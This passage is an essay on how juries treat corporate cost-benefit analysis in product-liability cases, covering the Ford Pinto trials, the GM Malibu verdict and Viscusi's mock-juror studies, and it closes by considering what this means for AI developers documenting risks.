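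The judge had kept the famous memo out of the trial, so it can't explain the award. The jurors had better evidence, including that Ford's own crash tests had shown the fuel tank's weakness and that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. They also heard about a 1971 report recommending that Ford put off protecting its fuel tanks until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. That report matches what people accuse Ford of doing much more closely than the memo does.

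Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a van hit a 1973 Pinto in August 1978 and three teenage girls died. Because the law was new, the judge limited the case to Ford's failure to warn owners or repair the car during the 41 days before the crash. He also excluded many of the company's internal documents. Ford had already announced a recall in June, and its lawyers argued that the van was going so fast that other small cars would have caught fire too. The jury acquitted Ford, which had faced at most $30,000 in fines, in March 1980.

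The civil jury considered Ford's choices over several years, while the criminal jury had to consider a few weeks in which Ford was at least doing something about the danger. The acquittal is therefore little evidence of whether the original design was reckless. It does suggest that recklessness can be harder to prove against a company that acts on a known fault, even late.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

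In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a crash in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu severely burned the people inside. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. The jury had made the award partly out of anger that the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

Did General Motors do wrong by making the comparison, or only by reaching a bad decision? Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, put a version of that question to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident caused by a safety problem, but some read about a company that had done no risk analysis, while others read about companies that had done different kinds of analysis.

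*Corporate Risk Analysis* found that a sound analysis did not make people less likely to award punitive damages. In his summary of an earlier version, Viscusi reports that systematic analysis made such awards more frequent. The paper also found that a company paid a larger penalty if it put a higher value on human life, as government agencies do. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's figure as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjusted their award.

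This could have a perverse result in the factory example. Valuing each injury at $50,000, the directors would record that the second safeguard prevents $5 million of harm. If they valued each injury at $500,000, they would record $50 million and buy the safeguard at any price below that. They would be treating their workers far better, but if they ever turned down a safeguard, a jury would start from a figure ten times larger.

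Jurors may have had a decent reason for some of their anger, since a company that knew people would burn and decided to save money seems more callous than one that never thought about it. But that can't explain why jurors were harsher on companies that placed a higher value on life.

Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compared the same sort of jurors with a sample of state judges. The judges made fewer mistakes about risk and were less inclined to demand zero risk. This difference matters because judges can reduce an excessive award, as they did for Ford and General Motors.

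### The reward for not measuring

If a written analysis increases the penalty, a company has a reason not to write one. Suppose it regularly finds faults that each cause $5 million of avoidable harm, which it has to pay for. One fault in four costs $1 million to remedy, and the others cost $8 million each. The company can't tell which is which without a study. The average remedy costs $6.25 million, which is more than the harm, so without a study the company will leave every fault alone.

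For simplicity, this example treats the study itself as free. The study would save the company $4 million on one fault in four, an average of $1 million per fault. But for the other three in four, the company would have a document showing that it knew about the harm and chose not to prevent it. If each such document added $2 million in expected punitive damages, the average penalty would be $1.5 million per fault. The company would then do better not to run the study, and people would suffer injuries that it could have prevented for a fifth of their cost. The company gains from the study only if the extra penalty per document is below about $1.3 million.

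These figures are invented, and companies may fear juries more than they need to. Viscusi's participants each answered a survey, whereas real jurors hear lawyers from both sides and argue with one another. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert disputed a related study by Viscusi and a colleague, who had argued that hindsight makes jurors poor judges of risk. MacCoun was not surprised by Viscusi's result, given the outcry over the Pinto. In a follow-up in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that awards varied with how the economic analysis was presented at trial, so a company may be able to explain a reasonable decision better than Ford or General Motors did.

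Kierans and colleagues argue instead that AI developers can reduce their liability by documenting risks thoroughly. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can help it in court and make insurance easier to get. As a warning, they point to Japan's nuclear industry, whose "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge left serious dangers in place before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

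The two sides are partly talking about different documents. A record that a company found a danger and dealt with it helps almost anywhere, but Viscusi's jurors objected to a record that a company found a danger, priced the remedy and decided against it. A developer with good reasons for that decision may still be better off writing them down, because a regulator or a judge will want to see them. If the remedy was cheap, the document will rightly make the developer look terrible.

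Courts could protect honest analysis by telling jurors that weighing costs against risks is not wrong in itself. But such instructions may not work, since the mock jurors in Viscusi's follow-up were unable or unwilling to follow a set designed to produce efficient awards. Courts should not keep every such analysis secret, because a company could then hide a reckless decision by attaching a calculation to it.

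A more reliable answer is to require developers to write down why they consider a risk acceptable, as the EU code does, so that they can't protect themselves by keeping no record. Where no such rule applies, the developer that tests most thoroughly and publishes most will give its opponents the most evidence. That favours companies that avoid investigating risks, unless courts are at least as hard on a developer that should have measured a danger and didn't.
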